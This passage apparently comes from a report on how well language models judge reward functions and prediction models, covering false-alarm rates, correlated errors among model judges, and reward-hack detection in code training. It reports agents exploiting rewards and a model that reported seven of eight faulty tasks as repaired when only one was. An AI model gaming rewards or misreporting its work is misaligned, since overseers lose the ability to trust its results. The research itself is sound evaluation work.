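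No published study appears to have tested whether language models can tell sound inferred rewards from faulty ones. The closest is Liu and Yang's audit of prediction models, which, like reward functions, turn a description of a situation into a number. Some of the planted flaws reversed the effect of a risk factor, much like a reversed sign in a reward. Others added a sudden step, which resembles a local error in a cost map. GPT-6 Astra had to query the models because it couldn't see their formulas, and the audits took a median of 16 minutes each.

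It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. If listing any problem counted as rejecting the model, its false-alarm rate would be 88%. Some of these reports were fair, since models trained on real patients have real irregularities. But across all the audits, 15% of the reports that a program could check described something the program could not find in the model.

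The hit rate may also overstate how well GPT-6 Astra finds flaws, because the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for and most of the flaws were large. The only flaw the model missed was the smallest of the reversals. A script written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, so organisers who know which faults they are worried about may not need a language model.

Older models also tend to raise false alarms. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave models a record that was enough to tell whether a source of rewards was accurate or reversed every result. A 72-billion-parameter model recognised every reversed source, but it called an accurate source reversed 38% of the time even when nothing in the game had changed. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so current models that reason first may well do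 better.

Models can also approve too readily. When developers train a model to write code, the reward often depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model judge whether new tests would catch wrong solutions that the existing tests had missed, then ran the new tests. In 61 cases, the model said a test would work and running it gave a clear answer. The model was right in only 31 of them. In one version of the experiment, it reported seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but only one was. People can miss flaws too. Rajan reports that after engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks in another benchmark, automated attacks still found weaknesses in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

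A model that does well on a trial set may do much worse in use. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a small model judged attempts to land a simulated craft on the left side. Before training, it chose correctly in 98% of pairs that compared a landing on the left with one on the right. During training, when the behaviour it compared was less clear-cut, it chose correctly only 60% to 69% of the time. A review whose decoys are obviously wrong could overrate a model in the same way.

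Errors matter more when a model's scores guide the search for a reward. *PCGRLLM* (2025) describes a system that writes rewards for generating game levels. In two versions of the method, results improved by 0.162 and 0.090 when the true score guided the search, but worsened by 0.211 and 0.056 when a language model's score did. The models date from early 2025, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* still warns against relying only on model judges.

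Asking several models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. It gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Choosing the strongest models may make this worse, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues suggest estimating shared errors from a small set of trusted examples, and decoys and controls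 could serve as that set.

The most promising use of a language model is to suggest faults rather than give verdicts. Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each suggestion before a person reads it. For the delivery robot, a model might suggest that the reward favours driving through the bus stop, and a program could then compute the routes to check. A courier would see only the suggestions that the program confirms, along with the trips that show them. The model may also do better when it compares two rewards. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* reports that models caught more cases of agents exploiting a reward when they compared trajectories than when they judged each one alone.

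Couriers should record their own verdicts before they see the model's list, or they may overlook the same things it does. They should review the case even when the list is empty, because the model may lack local information, such as the fact that the lawn was flooded.

Organisers can at least measure a model's hit and false-alarm rates cheaply, by giving it far more decoys and controls than any courier would tolerate. They need new decoys for this rather than repeated runs on the same ones. Liu and Yang audited each model three times, and GPT-6 Astra either found the flaw all three times or missed it all three times, so their 72 audits count as only 24. With so few, the 95% interval around its 96% hit rate runs from 80% to 99%.
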